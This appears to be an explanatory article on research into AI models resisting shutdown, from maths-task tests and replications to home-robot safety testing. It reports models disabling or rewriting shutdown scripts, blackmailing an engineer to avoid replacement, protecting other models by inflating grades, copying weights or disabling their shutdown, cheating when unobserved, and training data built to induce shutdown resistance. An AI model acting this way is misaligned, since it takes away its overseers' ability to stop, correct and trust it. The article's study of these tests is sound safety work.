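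In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the original instruction was clear enough. A person told to let a visitor take her pen during a maths quiz wouldn't normally hide it. Another critic thought the ambiguity explanation missed the point, since a system that avoids shutdown because it can't otherwise finish its work is behaving exactly as Omohundro argued it would. A reply distinguished this narrow resistance, tied to one assigned task, from a general tendency to stay on. If resistance is narrow, a clear rule that shutdown comes first may be enough. The critic expected such rules to fix one bad behaviour at a time, and the underlying reasoning to strengthen as companies train models on longer tasks.

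Palisade's researchers agree that the behaviour comes largely from a drive to complete the task, and say they never attributed it to a general will to survive. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes them as saying that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". Some models resisted even when the instructions put shutdown first, and ambiguity doesn't readily explain why moving an instruction to the system prompt made models less likely to follow it. Giving the models harder maths problems made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that they resisted because the easy problems looked like a trick.

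Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's instructions. This difference explains part of the disagreement, but DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most persistently.

An independent replication supports both Palisade's and DeepMind's measurements. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. The participant then used instructions modelled on DeepMind's, and the model resisted in none of another 100 runs. That result would have been almost impossible if the true rate were still 15%, but a rate of up to about 3% remains plausible. The project tested only o4-mini.

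### Finishing the task or staying on

A model that interferes with a shutdown may not do so for the same reason that a rabbit runs from a fox. In an article reported by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which drives to its charger when its battery runs low because its designers programmed it to. To tell a drive to finish a task from a drive to survive, researchers have to find situations in which the two lead to different behaviour.

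| Situation | A drive to finish the task predicts | A drive to survive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model has finished its work | No resistance | Resistance |
| Another system will finish the work | Little resistance | Resistance |
| Completing the work will switch the model off | Prompt completion | Delay |
| The model can stay on only by abandoning the work | It accepts the shutdown | It abandons the work |

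DeepMind tested the first of these situations, and all three of its models complied every time. A home robot that resisted shutdown halfway through the laundry but never after finishing it would fit the same pattern. If it also resisted when a second robot was ready to take over, the goal of getting the laundry done would be a poor explanation.

Making the shutdown permanent is a less decisive test of a survival drive, because it also removes any chance of finishing the task later. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, the models Palisade tested resisted more often when they were told "you will never run again". DeepMind found no such effect when it threatened models with replacement but made clear that shutdown took priority.

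Anthropic's blackmail tests seem to offer stronger evidence for self-preservation. Claude Opus 4, working as an assistant at a fictional company, read emails indicating that the company would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in about 84% of test cases, according to News Ghana. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes later Google DeepMind research that traced much of such behaviour to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, sabotage and scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing.

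### Models that protected other models

Kahn mainly discusses a study that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published in spring 2026. They gave seven models jobs at a fictional company. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the server files that held the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, which nobody had told the first model to prevent.

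All seven models sometimes protected another model by inflating its grades, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights to another server. Some graded accurately when they appeared to be observed but cheated when they didn't. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the deletion unethical and asking for an appeals process.

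Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

The scenario itself may have prompted the behaviour, as DeepMind found with the goal-stressing prompts. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the models learned of their relationship with the other model from documents in the test environment, and a language model could continue that material as a story about loyal colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when the researchers ran it in software that companies use to build real agents, although the scenario was still invented.

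The researchers don't know the cause. Their possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data and safety training that makes models too reluctant to cause harm. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes them as also suggesting "something resembling AI solidarity". The models protected even other models they had worked with badly, although less strongly, so loyalty to a trusted partner can't fully explain the behaviour. Researchers could test the harm explanation by asking the same models to delete something else valuable and irreplaceable, such as a company's only copy of its accounts. If the models were equally reluctant, that would suggest they avoid destruction in general.

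Whatever the cause, the result matters when one AI model supervises another. OpenAI's stop system, Control Room, can act on a monitoring model's decision. If that monitor behaved like the models in the Berkeley study, it might report that a faulty agent was working normally.

### Tests of newer models

The models in the maths study date from 2025, but two Chinese groups have tested systems released in the second half of 2026. Fangcun AI, an independent group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests when given only a warning, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

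In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite an order not to interfere with it. The Berkeley study found the opposite, although with a different model and in different circumstances. The model's behavior here fits Fangcun's explanation that its drive to finish a job can override caution.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a separate assessment of its flagship model. Concordia agreed on its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown in 40% of relevant runs without DeepSeek's added safety controls and in 12% with them.

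The shutdown in this test was due after the task was done, when a drive to finish it should give the model no reason to resist. But in at least one run the model kept working after that, so it may not have treated the task as complete. Faisal notes that the public summary omits the number of cases, the prompts and the permissions. The explanation could depend on any of these.

Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia saw signs of this in 80% of the runs without guardrails. If the 40% figure for resistance covers the same runs, at least half of the runs with resistance also showed these signs, because only 20% of all runs showed none. This could distort the results either way, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might treat the shutdown as a puzzle, as Gemini's reasoning suggested.

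### What training can change

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found that ordinary-looking training data can make a model more likely to resist shutdown. They searched automatically for training sets of about 150 examples each that would produce an unwanted behaviour without appearing to be about it. Their collection contains 6,575 sets covering eight behaviours, including shutdown resistance.

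People found these effects hard to predict. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read samples of the data correctly identified a behaviour it would cause, when guessing would have given 50%. The sets were found using a model with 1.7 billion weights, but many also worked on larger models and on models from other families. Ye and colleagues scored the models' written answers, so their results don't show how often these models would interfere with a working stop control.

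The researchers built these sets deliberately, but companies can also cause side effects by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business examples that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after its release, and Anthropic used what it learned to improve the next version's training. A robot maker could similarly train a model to fold clothes and load dishwashers without noticing that the training had also changed how the model responds to shutdown. The company should repeat its shutdown tests after each update, including updates unrelated to safety.

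Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in tests that explicitly allowed shutdown, and Concordia reported substantial safety gains between the April and August versions of V4 Pro. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) reports Concordia's warning that the gains depend on safeguards that skilled users can bypass. Since DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, someone building a robot could download them and run the model without those safeguards.

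### From the test room to the hallway

Stopping a home robot while it is carrying laundry interrupts an unfinished task, the situation in which models have resisted shutdown most. But a home robot's model may have no access to the code that controls the stop, and the laboratory percentages don't transfer to a product with different permissions and instructions. The robot-dog test shows that a language model can obstruct a physical robot's shutdown when its designers leave that code accessible to the model, but not how often robots on sale would do so.

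There is little evidence from everyday use. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of AI systems acting deceptively or against users' intentions among 180,000 transcripts, or about 0.4%. That count includes many kinds of misbehaviour besides shutdown resistance. Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour from its blackmail tests in real use of Claude.

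The maths test also put nobody in danger, as Thorstad points out. A model that resists shutdown during a maths test might stop at once if it were controlling a robot and a child were in the way. But it might also fail to recognise the danger, and a stop control has to work in that case too.

Even a low rate of resistance would matter in a device that people stop often. If a robot resisted 2% of mid-task stops, independently each time, a household that stopped it mid-task once a week would have about a 65% chance of meeting resistance at least once in a year. A maker would need about 300 trials without any resistance to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. With only ten such trials, the maker could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 26%.

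A maker can run most of those trials in simulation, stopping the robot at different points in its chores and keeping the shutdown rule in the same place as in the finished product. It should then repeat some on the real robot, with the language model instructed to keep it moving. If the robot still stops every time, its emergency stop doesn't depend on the model.
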